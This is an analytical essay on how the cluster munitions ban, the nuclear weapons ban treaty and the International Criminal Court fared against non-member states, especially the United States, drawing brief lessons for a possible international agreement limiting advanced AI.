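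The coalition also lists Textron among the companies that stopped partly because financial institutions kept asking about the weapon. That may be true, but Textron itself cited export approvals. Two other American companies on the coalition's list had little to lose by stopping. Orbital ATK made a rocket motor used only in Textron's weapon, so that business ended when Textron stopped. Lockheed Martin made artillery rockets that carried bomblets, but it could keep the army as a customer without them because, from 2015, the army replaced these rockets with a version that releases 160,000 tungsten fragments instead.

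Investors had a clearer role in Singapore. Singapore Technologies Engineering, the country's only manufacturer, announced in November 2015 that it no longer made cluster munitions or antipersonnel mines. Its president, Tan Pheng Hock, explained the decision in a letter to PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns against investment in these weapons. He wrote that one reason was that "we often get asked by the investment community" about them. This is the best evidence of investor pressure in any of the cases, because an executive cited it in writing. The letter does not show how much the company was giving up or whether Singapore's armed forces still wanted to buy the weapons. Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, owns about half of the firm, so the government presumably did not object strongly.

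South Korea had two long-standing manufacturers, Hanwha and Poongsan. In 2020 Hanwha moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company, Korea Defense Industry, and sold its controlling stake. Hanwha seems to have sold mainly because a reputation for making banned weapons hurt it with customers and investors in Europe, where it also sells solar panels. The sale improved Hanwha's reputation, but production in South Korea continued. In June 2025 the country's defence ministry confirmed that a contractor had produced cluster munitions the year before. It did not name the company and would not say which types were made.

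Israel's case began in the same way. In 2018 Elbit Systems, a private arms company with shareholders around the world, bought Israel Military Industries and acquired its M999, a new artillery shell that releases bomblets. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) reports that Elbit cancelled the shell after a backlash from investors in countries that had joined the convention. In October 2020 Elbit confirmed in writing that it had stopped producing and selling the M999 and all other munitions the convention prohibits.

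### How much the investors mattered

Investors who refuse to hold a company's shares put pressure on it because the exclusion covers its whole business. A fund that will not invest in a cluster munitions manufacturer will not invest in its helicopter or solar panel business either, so a large company can lose investors over a very small product. Its executives also have to keep answering questions about that product. The exclusion does not take money out of the company, since somebody else buys the shares.

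The convention bans assistance with production but does not mention investment. At least 38 parties and signatories interpret the ban on assistance to include financing, while Germany, Japan and Sweden disagree. Eleven parties have passed laws that explicitly prohibit investment in cluster munitions. Elsewhere, some banks and pension funds have made their own rules, so a fund manager in Germany, Japan or Sweden may refuse an investment that the government considers lawful.

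Hunt (2020), who works for the campaign group Mines Action Canada, argues in *Stigmatizing Cluster Munitions* that the campaign to stigmatize these weapons worked. In 2017 PAX counted 166 financial institutions with $31 billion invested in cluster munitions producers. A year later it counted 88 institutions with $9 billion invested. Hunt also writes that at least two producers in countries outside the treaty cited the investment environment when they stopped making the weapons.

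The fall from $31 billion to $9 billion overstates how much investors withdrew from producers. As Hunt acknowledges, part of it came from two companies ending production, which removed their shareholders from the count without their selling anything. Only the part that came from investors withdrawing could have put pressure on companies.

The timing also suggests that exclusion by investors was rarely enough on its own. Norway's government pension fund, one of the world's largest investors, excluded Poongsan in 2006, Hanwha by early 2008 and Textron in early 2009. Hanwha kept the business for another twelve years and Textron for seven, and Textron left when its export sales were also in trouble. Investor pressure probably made a weak product harder to defend inside the company, but there is little sign that it made companies drop products that were selling well.

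### Use and production since 2010

Researchers have not confirmed that any party has used, produced or transferred cluster munitions since joining the convention, apart from transfers the treaty allows, such as those for destruction. The Cluster Munition Coalition counted ten non-parties that used them between August 2010 and mid-2025: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Libya, Myanmar, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Syria, Thailand and Ukraine. Iran, also a non-party, has since used them repeatedly in Israel.

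Mali, a party to the treaty, may be an exception to the other parties' record. Someone used cluster munitions in the north of the country in May 2026, but nobody has established who. Mine Action Review, which monitors clearance work, suggests that Africa Corps, the Russian force fighting alongside Mali's army, may have supplied the weapons. It argues that if Mali's forces or their Russian contractors fired them, Mali broke the treaty, because a party is responsible for the foreign forces it hires.

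UN News (2025) reported that eighteen countries have stopped producing cluster munitions and that all of them except Argentina are now parties to the treaty. Some of this reflects which countries chose to join, since Germany, Britain, Italy and several others apparently stopped production before the treaty bound them. Still, they were serious military users, and Britain had fired cluster munitions in Iraq. Parties have also destroyed all the stocks they declared, 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. But in 2011 the United States reported owning more than six million cluster munitions, about four times as many as the parties have destroyed.

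Eighteen countries outside the ban still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to. The 2026 edition of the coalition's survey found evidence of new production in nine of them: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. The previous edition found such evidence in four. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the survey, adds that researchers put Ukraine on the list of producers only because they had re-examined evidence of a 2019 missile test.

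The treaty still affects foreign manufacturers when they enter countries that have joined it. At an arms fair in Paris in June 2024, Indian and South Korean exhibitors promoted artillery shells containing bomblets. Under French law, trading in cluster munitions or encouraging that trade carries a sentence of up to ten years in prison. Amnesty's French branch alerted the organisers, who closed the displays. The exhibitors lost some publicity in France but remained free to produce and sell the shells at home.

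### The erosion since 2023

The United States had largely stopped using cluster munitions before the treaty took effect. Its last major use was in Iraq in 2003, followed by a single strike in Yemen in 2009. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped that deadline in 2017 because safer replacements were not ready.

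In July 2023 the Biden administration began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary artillery shells. The administration had announced at least seven transfers by October 2024. Officials said the artillery bomblets had a failure rate of no more than 2.35%, but they classified the test data. Older figures for the same types range from 6% to 14%. Some of the shells travelled across Germany from the depot at Miesau. Leaders of at least 22 countries expressed concern, most of them from parties to the ban carrying out their duty under it to discourage use, but the deliveries continued. In July 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives voted 42 to 15 against an amendment to stop such exports.

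Lithuania's departure is harder to explain by military need. Humanity & Inclusion, as Handicap International is now called in English, notes that Lithuania had never owned, produced or used cluster munitions and was one of the treaty's first signatories. In 2015 it was the lead co-sponsor of the first annual UN resolution supporting the ban. In July 2024 its parliament voted 103 to 1 to leave, according to Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that such conventions matter "when all countries adhere to them", and Russia did not.

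Lithuania's withdrawal reflects the same selection effect. Joining the ban had required no sacrifice, and Lithuania left just as easily once keeping its promise looked burdensome. It was the first state to leave a humanitarian treaty banning a whole class of weapons, and the first withdrawals from the landmine ban took effect nine months later.

Support for the UN resolution has also fallen, from 148 votes in 2023 to 138 in December 2025, when the United States opposed it for the first time. Russia cast the only other vote against it. China produces cluster munitions but regularly votes in favour, so a yes vote is weak evidence of a government's plans.

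Casualties have risen too. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) records 1,063 people killed or injured in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine. The total for 2024 was 314, but it left out about 40 attacks in Ukraine for which researchers had no casualty figures, so the real increase was probably smaller.

The parties held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. They condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone in any circumstances, according to a Cambodian official cited in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). They had condemned use in the same terms in 2024. They also agreed a five-year action plan. It covers climate and environmental risks in clearing land more fully than the previous plan, according to *New cluster munition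 action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) by CEOBS, a British environmental research group. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan (2022-2026)* (2026), from July, recorded the parties' "deep regret" over Lithuania's withdrawal and invited it to return.

### When a government wants the product

Another company took up the M999 shell after Elbit dropped it. In 2018 the Israeli government had set up Tomer, a new state-owned arms company with no restriction on making cluster munitions. The US Army, which had been testing the M999 since 2017, adopted it under the name XM1208. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a three-year, $210 million contract with Tomer without inviting other bids. The Intercept, which revealed the deal, calls it the Pentagon's largest purchase from an Israeli company in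 records going back 18 years.

Each shell releases nine bomblets, which each contain 1,200 pieces of tungsten and burst in the air. The army says that less than 1% will fail to explode. There are no public figures from combat, and an earlier Israeli design gives a reason to doubt the army's estimate. The manufacturer of that design claimed a failure rate below 0.1%, but researchers in Lebanon found that about 10% of the bomblets had not exploded.

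The investors who had influenced Elbit could not influence Tomer, because the Israeli state is its only owner. The product also mattered far more to Tomer, since this one order was worth more than its $173 million in sales the year before the contract became public. Elbit may not have left the business completely. A US Army document from 2024 lists it as a production partner for the XM1208, and Elbit did not answer The Intercept's questions about this.

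| Company | What it did | Demand from governments | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textron (United States) | Stopped in 2016 | The Pentagon had not budgeted for new ones since 2007, and exports were hard to get approved | No American production so far; the Pentagon ordered from Israel in 2025 |
| Singapore Technologies Engineering | Announced its exit in 2015 | No public sign of any | No known production, but Singapore has not renounced it |
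| Hanwha (South Korea) | Sold the business in 2020 | South Korea keeps the weapon for a war with the North | A South Korean contractor was producing in 2024 |
| Elbit (Israel) | Cancelled the M999 after buying its maker in 2018 | The US Army wanted the shell | State-owned Tomer took it over |

Pressure on companies worked best where the product was embarrassing, had few customers and was a small part of the business. Textron and Singapore Technologies Engineering could both stop production without hurting the rest of their business, and no government intervened to keep it going. In South Korea and Israel, the military was still buying, and production moved to owners with less to fear from foreign investors. Investors can do very little about this kind of leakage, which is between companies rather than countries. A frontier AI developer would be even harder to pressure, since its most capable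 models are its main product.

The companies' exits had some lasting effect. By February 2026 no American company had made cluster munitions for a decade, according to a joint statement by campaign groups that FCNL (2026) published, and the army had to get its new shell from abroad. The lack of domestic production probably added cost and delay. But production can restart, and the coalition's researchers see signs that the United States intends to resume it at home.

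In August 2026, the State Department notified Congress of a transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine. According to Handicap International, Turkish, Bulgarian and American firms would carry nearly 50,000 of the American-made weapons from Türkiye. Bulgaria has been a party to the convention since 2011 and passed a law to enforce it in 2015. Its government therefore has the legal power to keep the Bulgarian firm out of the deal, without having to persuade investors or shame anyone. But it would have to use that power against a shipment that both the American and Ukrainian governments want.

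## The nuclear weapons ban and the nuclear-armed states

The nine states with nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel) all stayed away in 2017 when most of the world's governments negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The nine see no substitute for their nuclear weapons, whereas armies that gave up landmines or cluster bombs could usually do the same job with another weapon.

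### A ban without the owners

The treaty grew out of frustration with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and the five that already had them promised to pursue disarmament. By the early 2010s, many states without the weapons thought the five were not keeping their promise. They borrowed methods from the campaign against landmines, starting with conferences on what nuclear weapons do to people. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open talks that no single state could block.

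On the first day of the talks, in March 2017, the American ambassador Nikki Haley stood outside the hall with about 20 other ambassadors to announce a boycott. Japan sent a diplomat, who denounced the talks and left. The Netherlands took part because its parliament had insisted on it, and was the only NATO member to do so. The Strategist's *Nuclear norms and the UN ban treaty* (2017) records that 122 states voted for the text on 7 July. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

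Parties to the nuclear weapons ban may not develop, test, produce, possess, transfer or use nuclear weapons, or let another state station them on their territory, according to a summary by the Dutch campaign site nonukes.nl. They also may not threaten to use them, which rules out nuclear deterrence. A ban on assistance makes it hard for a member to rely on a "nuclear umbrella", an ally's promise to defend it with nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can join if it accepts a deadline for destroying its arsenal, but none has joined. The treaty took effect in January 2021 after fifty ratifications. By mid-2026, 99 states had signed, ratified or acceded to it, according to a campaign count in NTD's *US Spends More Than All Other Nuclear States Combined on Nuclear Weapons*.

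Supporters of the treaty never expected the nuclear-armed states to sign soon. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty, hoped that a legal ban would make the weapons shameful. It hoped that voters in allied countries would then press their governments to send American bombs home or give up American nuclear protection, and that banks would stop lending to the manufacturers. This would make the arsenals more expensive and harder to defend in public. *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War* reports that when the parties first met, in Vienna in 2022, they pledged to "harness the public conscience".

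Stigmatising nuclear weapons was harder than stigmatising landmines. Mines were injuring people every day, so governments could respond to public disgust by using fewer of them. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the treaty's supporters had to turn people against possessing the weapons and threatening to use them. The nuclear-armed states believe this deterrence prevents the weapons from being used.

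### Arsenals since 2017

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates the size of nuclear arsenals every January, and its latest figures are in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

| | Around the time of the vote | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones | About 14,900 (January 2017) | About 12,200 (January 2026) |
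| Warheads deployed on missiles or at bomber bases | About 4,150 (January 2017) | About 4,000 (January 2026) |
| China's warheads | About 270 (January 2017) | About 620 (January 2026) |
| North Korea's warheads | 10 to 20 (January 2017) | About 60 (January 2026) |
| Yearly spending by all nine states | No comparable estimate; about $73 billion in 2020 | $119 billion in 2025 |

The total has fallen because Russia and the United States have been dismantling warheads they retired after the Cold War, for years faster than anyone deployed new ones, and not because of restraint. SIPRI found that the number of warheads deployed with operational forces was already growing by 2020, even though the overall inventory had shrunk. It expects the total to start rising soon.

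All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. China has loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile in 2021 and now plans to buy 12 American aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, which would restore the nuclear role its air force lost in the 1990s. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in French warheads and said France would no longer disclose how many it has. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

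ICAN's *Premeditated* (2026) puts the 2025 increase in nuclear weapons spending at $16.8 billion, or 19%. The United States spent $69.2 billion, more than the other eight nuclear-armed states combined. Middle East Online's *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals* notes that ICAN began tracking this spending only in 2020, so its figures cannot show what was normal before the treaty. Inflation also accounts for some of the growth since then.

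These trends can't show whether the treaty failed. Much of the spending follows from decisions made before the vote. The Obama administration planned the current American programme, and Britain's parliament voted to replace its missile submarines in July 2016. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's build-up would have pushed spending up with or without a ban. The treaty also condemns all nine nuclear-armed states, and none has joined, so there is no comparison group to show whether they would have built even more without it.

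However, the trends make a large early effect very unlikely. If nuclear weapons were becoming embarrassing, leaders would probably play them down. But Macron announced the French increase in a speech, and SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says that some world leaders now promote nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

### Whether public support survives counter-arguments

The supporters' plan depended on voters in democracies, and here there is experimental evidence. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, surveyed 1,219 Americans in August 2019. One randomly chosen group simply said whether the United States should join. The other groups first read one of four messages against joining. Three used arguments that the American government makes, and one concerned the views of other people. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023),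 in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis and confirmed the results:

| Message | What respondents read | Change in support for joining |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | The treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 points |
| Security | The country needs its weapons for protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 points |
| Group | People like the respondent oppose the treaty | −10.4 points |
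| Norms | The ban would undermine the NPT | −8.4 points |

The standard errors are about 4.5 points, so the first two effects are statistically clear and the last is borderline. Without any message, 72% of women and 58% of men favoured joining, or about 65% overall if the sample was evenly split between women and men. One paragraph on weak verification therefore reduced support from a clear majority to a minority.

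None of the messages had much effect on how people felt about nuclear weapons themselves, but Americans who disliked the weapons became less willing to join this treaty. This is a mixed result for a campaign that relies on stigma to build support for joining.

*Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports a parallel experiment by the same three researchers on 1,333 people in Japan, with very different results. Among those who read no counter-argument, 75% wanted Japan to join and 17.7% were opposed. Each of the other groups read one claim: that the treaty might undermine American protection, that it lacked proper verification, that it might damage the NPT, or that 74% of people like them opposed it, a made-up figure. Support stayed between 72% and 75% in every group. With roughly 265 people per group, the survey could have missed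 a shift of a few points, but a drop as large as the American one would have shown up.

Japan's history is the obvious explanation for this public support. The timing may have helped too, since the survey began on 9 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, when the victims are in the news. But even support that arguments did not shift has not been enough to make the Japanese government join the ban. The campaigner Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From banning nuclear weapons to abolishing them"), describes a debate in Japan about relaxing its own rules to let American nuclear weapons into the country.

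Dutch surveys show how much depends on the question. In a YouGov poll of 1,029 people in late 2020, 78% wanted the Netherlands to join, according to nonukes.nl, and 68% still did after reading that NATO allies were pressing the country not to. ICAN (2021) reported similar majorities in Belgium, Denmark, Iceland, Italy and Spain. But in September 2020, 1,603 Dutch adults had rated several ways of joining, each separately. This was a survey rather than an experiment, and its results were less encouraging for the campaign:

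- 59% supported joining only when all the nuclear-armed states did.
- 49% supported joining only together with other European NATO members.
- 48% supported joining whatever other countries did.
- 13% thought the Netherlands should never join.

Nearly everyone could accept the treaty in principle, but only about half would go ahead without the nuclear-armed states, and the only treaty on offer is one without them. Many of those who said yes to a simple question were probably imagining a world where everybody disarms.

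All of these surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. For *Hawks in the making* (2023), Michal Onderco, Michal Smetana and Tom Etienne surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022. After the invasion, respondents viewed nuclear deterrence more favourably, and their support for removing American weapons had dropped significantly. Support for joining the ban also fell, according to the *Report on the impact of the Russian invasion of Ukraine* by Salisbury CND, an anti-nuclear group that had no reason to exaggerate the fall. In *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a reply to the replication, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons wondered how their own results would look after the invasion.

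### Banks and pension funds

In January 2018, six months after the UN vote, the largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, said it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapons makers, citing changes in society, including at the international level. This is decent evidence that the treaty had some influence. But Norway's government fund began excluding such companies more than a decade before the treaty existed.

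PAX and ICAN counted more than 300 financial institutions backing nuclear weapons makers in 2021 and about 260 in early 2025, but the value of that backing rose. In another Dutch survey, nonukes.nl's *Opinion poll*, a majority wanted banks to stop investing in these companies. Most governments disagree. In 2025 the European Commission proposed that certain sustainable-investment rules should exclude only weapons banned by treaties that most EU members have joined, which covers landmines and cluster munitions but not nuclear weapons.

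Investor exclusions contributed to a few companies' decisions to stop making cluster munitions, a small product line that governments were buying little of. Nuclear contracts, by contrast, last for decades and come from customers who will pay almost any price. If private companies lost interest, the state could do the work itself. In 2021, Britain took direct ownership of the company that makes its warheads, though for unrelated reasons.

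### Pressure on allies

In October 2016, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against holding talks on a nuclear weapons ban, and to stay away if the talks went ahead. In it, the United States warned that a ban could restrict joint nuclear planning and the movement of American ships and aircraft, even if it never joined. The paper is better evidence than any warhead count that the United States took the treaty seriously. Like the campaigners, it expected the ban to work through American allies.

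Japan came under similar pressure. A former official quoted by Baron, Gibbons and Herzog recalled "persistent interference from the United States" when Tokyo was considering whether to take part. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017. Swedish newspapers then reported that the American defence secretary, Jim Mattis, had warned that signing could harm military cooperation. Sweden announced in 2019 that it would not sign for the time being, and it joined NATO in 2024.

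Pressure worked less well on governments that had already committed. In October 2020 the Trump administration wrote to states that had ratified the treaty, calling ratification "a strategic error" and urging them to withdraw. None did, and the treaty received its fiftieth ratification within days. Most of these states hosted no American nuclear weapons and had no American security guarantee to lose.

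NATO says publicly that the ban conflicts with membership of a nuclear alliance. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands nevertheless sent observers to the parties' first meeting in 2022. No NATO member sent observers to the third meeting, in March 2025.

The European Leadership Network commentary *At cross purposes* (2026) questions whether the conflict is real, pointing to New Zealand and the Philippines, two treaty members that cooperate closely with the American military. The Philippines is the more persuasive example because it is a formal American ally close to China. New Zealand lost its American security guarantee in the 1980s after refusing visits by nuclear ships. Neither country had nuclear bombs on its soil when it joined the treaty, so their experience is weak evidence of what Germany would face if it sent home the American bombs it hosts.

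### The case against the treaty

de Champchesnel (2021), in *The TPNW enters into force*, makes the basic legal objection. The ban binds only its members, and they had all promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons. This is the selection effect in almost pure form. The new duties that matter, such as refusing to host weapons or help with nuclear planning, would constrain the American allies that stayed out.

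Critics also argue that the ban divides the non-proliferation system by giving frustrated governments a rival forum, but this charge looks weak so far. The NPT is in poor shape, and its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. But the first of those failures was in 2015, two years before the ban existed, and Russia alone blocked agreement at the second. Haggag blames the nuclear-armed states for modernising their forces instead of disarming. Supporters add that the ban requires members to keep their existing nuclear inspections, and no member has left the NPT. The two groups of states do, however, put considerable effort into criticising each other.

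The complaint that the treaty puts pressure only on democracies is harder to answer. Activists can lobby the Dutch parliament or picket a British submarine base, but nobody can run such a campaign in North Korea, and Russia and China would not tolerate much of one. If the ban had succeeded only in Europe, it would have weakened one side. Supporters reply that disapproval from other governments can also put pressure on autocracies. Their best example is the G20 summit of November 2022, where Russia and China accepted a declaration calling the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", five months after the ban's members had condemned all nuclear threats. But Russia kept making nuclear threats, and in 2024 it widened the circumstances in which its doctrine allows nuclear use.

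The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" and called on all other states to join, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund and left its long-term financing unresolved, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. Members can do useful work by aiding victims without the nuclear-armed states, but this leaves countries such as Kazakhstan and Kiribati seeking money to repair damage from those states' tests.

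### A technology its holders think they cannot lose

The nuclear ban is the closest of the weapons treaties to an AI agreement because the states that reject it believe joining could endanger their security. American and Chinese officials increasingly say the same about giving up leadership in AI. Since 2017, public disapproval has not led any nuclear-armed state to accept a significant limit, and there is little reason to expect it to have more effect on a government that thinks its rival is about to build a decisive AI system.

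The middle powers most likely to lead an AI coalition include allies that depend on the United States for defence, and many of them also buy American chips, cloud services and models. The United States could threaten to withhold any of these. Sweden backed away from the nuclear ban over military cooperation alone.

In the American experiment, the most damaging argument against the treaty was that nobody could verify or enforce it. An AI agreement would be open to the same argument if its inspectors could not enter the leading developers' data centres. Polls show broad support for limits on superintelligence, but that support may be just as fragile once a government argues against them.

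Unlike nuclear weapons makers, AI developers depend on private investors and millions of paying customers, many of them abroad. This weakness would matter less if the American government became a developer's main customer or paid for the most capable models itself.

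## The International Criminal Court and the American campaign against it

Unlike the weapons bans, the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague claims power over soldiers and officials from countries that have not joined it. It tries people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and, under narrower rules, aggression. The United States has opposed the court's power over outsiders since before the court existed, and in October 2026 it imposed sanctions on the whole institution.

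### The vote in Rome

About 160 governments spent five weeks in Rome in the summer of 1998 writing the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute. The United States had backed the UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda and wanted a permanent court too, but one that could not try American soldiers without American consent. On the final night, 17 July, its delegation proposed an amendment requiring this. Norway moved that the conference take no action on the amendment, and won 113 to 17. The United States then called for a vote on the whole text and lost 120 to 7, with 21 abstentions. China and Israel said they had also voted against it.

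van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, sets out the rule that emerged. The court has jurisdiction over crimes by members' nationals anywhere, and over crimes on members' territory by anyone. An American soldier accused of torturing a prisoner in Afghanistan, which joined in 2003, is therefore within its reach, but one accused of the same crime in Iraq, which never joined, is not. The Security Council can also refer a situation in any country to the court. The court has to stand aside if a government is genuinely investigating the crime itself.

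The American objection has a respectable basis. Marc Weller's *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) traces it to the old principle that no state has to answer to an international tribunal without agreeing to it. But the ICC tries people rather than states, and any country may try foreigners for crimes on its own soil. France, for example, can try an American for a murder in Paris without US consent. Weller argues that if each state can do this alone, states can also jointly give that power to an international court.

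If members only pool their own powers in the court, it can do no more than they could. Afghanistan had agreed to leave American troops to American courts, so on this view it had no jurisdiction over them to lend. *The Conferred Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court* (Sadat, 2024) rejects this theory and argues that states confer jurisdiction on the court without transferring a piece of their own. The court went further in a case about Myanmar, a non-party, holding that its 120 founding members could create an institution with authority in the common interest of all states. Weller finds that argument "somewhat daring". The territorial argument is much more ordinary, and it covers most of the cases that worry the United States. The court's power over sitting heads of state from non-parties is easier to dispute, because national courts normally cannot try them.

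President Clinton signed the Rome Statute on 31 December 2000, but advised against ratifying it until the court had met American concerns. In a 2001 speech, Senator Jesse Helms urged the Bush administration to "simply un-sign the Rome Statute" (quoted in *The Icc and Non-party States*). In May 2002 the administration more or less did so, telling the UN that the United States would not ratify and had no obligations from Clinton's signature. Other governments kept joining. *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons 2009) notes that Senegal was the first to ratify, in February 1999, and that more than half the world's states had done so eight years later.

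### Aid cuts and agreements not to surrender Americans

The statute took effect on 1 July 2002. A month later Bush signed the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which had three main parts:

- It barred American agencies from helping the court, with an exception for bringing some foreign suspects to justice.
- It cut off military aid to the court's members from July 2003. NATO countries and some other allies were exempt, and the president could grant waivers.
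- It let the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans held by the court. Critics called it the Hague Invasion Act.

American diplomats meanwhile asked governments around the world to promise not to hand Americans to the court without American consent. They relied on Article 98 of the statute, which stops the court from demanding a suspect if surrender would break a member's agreement with the country that sent the person there. American lawyers thought this allowed new agreements covering any American citizen. The European Union disagreed, concluding in September 2002 that members of the court who signed the American draft would break their obligations.

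The United States also sent its requests to countries outside the court, which might join later or arrest an American on the court's behalf. Tan's *The Proliferation of Bilateral Non-Surrender Agreements Among Non-Ratifiers of the Rome Statute* discusses one such agreement, with the Philippines. Around 100 governments eventually signed, including more than 40 members of the court, while more than 50 publicly refused.

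In July 2003 the United States suspended military aid to 35 members that had not signed. Officials put the amount at about $48 million, a small sum when divided among 35 countries. Congress added cuts in economic aid in late 2004.

American commanders soon complained that Latin American officers who could no longer train in the United States because of the cuts were going elsewhere, including to China. In 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the policy to "shooting ourselves in the foot". Congress restored training that year and lifted the remaining limits on military aid in 2008. No member had left the court because of the campaign.

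### Kelley's study of who signed

The American campaign created an unusually good test of whether treaties constrain their members. States had joined the court before they knew they would lose American aid for it, so the loss could not have affected their decision to join.

Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, examined why some governments signed the non-surrender agreements and others refused. Kelley combined a campaign coalition's record of each country's position with measures of that country's political system and rule of law. The study compared states that signed with those that refused, including both members and non-members of the court, and examined the reasons governments gave.

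American power and the threat of losing military aid explained only part of the pattern of signatures. Many governments that refused to sign stressed the moral value of the court, and those with a strong rule of law at home also stressed the importance of keeping a commitment. Kelley concluded that such commitments "do not just screen states; they also constrain". This directly answers von Stein's argument that treaties mostly select states that would have complied anyway.

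Public explanations are imperfect evidence, since a government that refuses a superpower will probably cite principle whatever its real reasons. Countries with strong legal systems are also often rich or in NATO, and the NATO members had no military aid at stake. The refusals of countries that lost something are more convincing. Costa Rica asked the United States to spare it from the aid freeze, but still did not sign. Some countries with strong legal systems did sign. One was Botswana, a member of the court with one of the best legal records in Africa, whose government spent days denying that it had signed.

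So the commitment had some force, but the penalties for keeping it were fairly small. Even then, more than 40 members accepted an agreement that the EU considered a breach. Signing also had little practical effect for them, because the court had not charged any Americans. A middle power threatened with losing advanced chips or American military protection would face a much harder choice than most of the countries Kelley studied.

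### American help for the court

The United States was friendlier to the court when the targets were American adversaries or people it had no interest in protecting. In March 2005 it abstained instead of vetoing a Security Council resolution that referred the atrocities in Darfur, in western Sudan, to the court. The resolution exempted personnel serving there from states, other than Sudan, that had not joined the court. In 2011 the United States voted to refer Libya to the court. American officials also helped bring two African rebel commanders, Bosco Ntaganda and Dominic Ongwen, into the court's custody.

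In the most revealing case, the United States backed the court's investigation of Russians for crimes in Ukraine. Russia is not a member, and Ukraine did not join until 2025, but Ukraine had earlier accepted the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory. When the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023, President Biden called it justified. Congress had already loosened its restrictions to allow help with the investigation, and that July Biden ordered agencies to share evidence. The Pentagon had resisted for months because it feared setting a precedent. That fear was reasonable because the same legal basis would allow the court to try an American for crimes in Afghanistan.

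Supporters of the court can fairly say that the United States came to find it useful, as Bower would predict. But the United States still did not accept the rule for its own citizens, and it quickly stopped cooperating when the court turned its attention to an American ally.

### Sanctions on officials, then on the court

In March 2020 the court's appeals judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that could cover American soldiers and CIA officers as well as the Taliban and Afghan forces. In September the first Trump administration sanctioned the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and a senior colleague. Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. Five months later the new prosecutor, Karim Khan, announced that the investigation would focus on the Taliban and Islamic State, citing limited resources. Judges have since closed the part that could have covered American troops.

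It is hard to say how much the sanctions contributed to this, because they were no longer in force when Khan made that decision and the Taliban had just taken over the country. But the United States got the result it wanted on the one investigation that threatened its own forces.

The second round of sanctions followed the arrest warrants of November 2024 for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant. Israel is not a member, but the court counts Palestine as one and so claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza. Trump signed a new sanctions order in February 2025 and applied it first to Khan, then to judges and deputy prosecutors. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) records two more designations on 18 August 2026, including that of the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan. By then the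 list included nine of the 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, Khan and a trial lawyer, according to the court's statement, *The ICC Strongly Rejects New US Sanctions Designations* (2026). MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three judges are suing to overturn the sanctions and the order behind them.

On 9 October 2026 the administration sanctioned the court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ..." (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). He also said that the United States expected its allies to join in.

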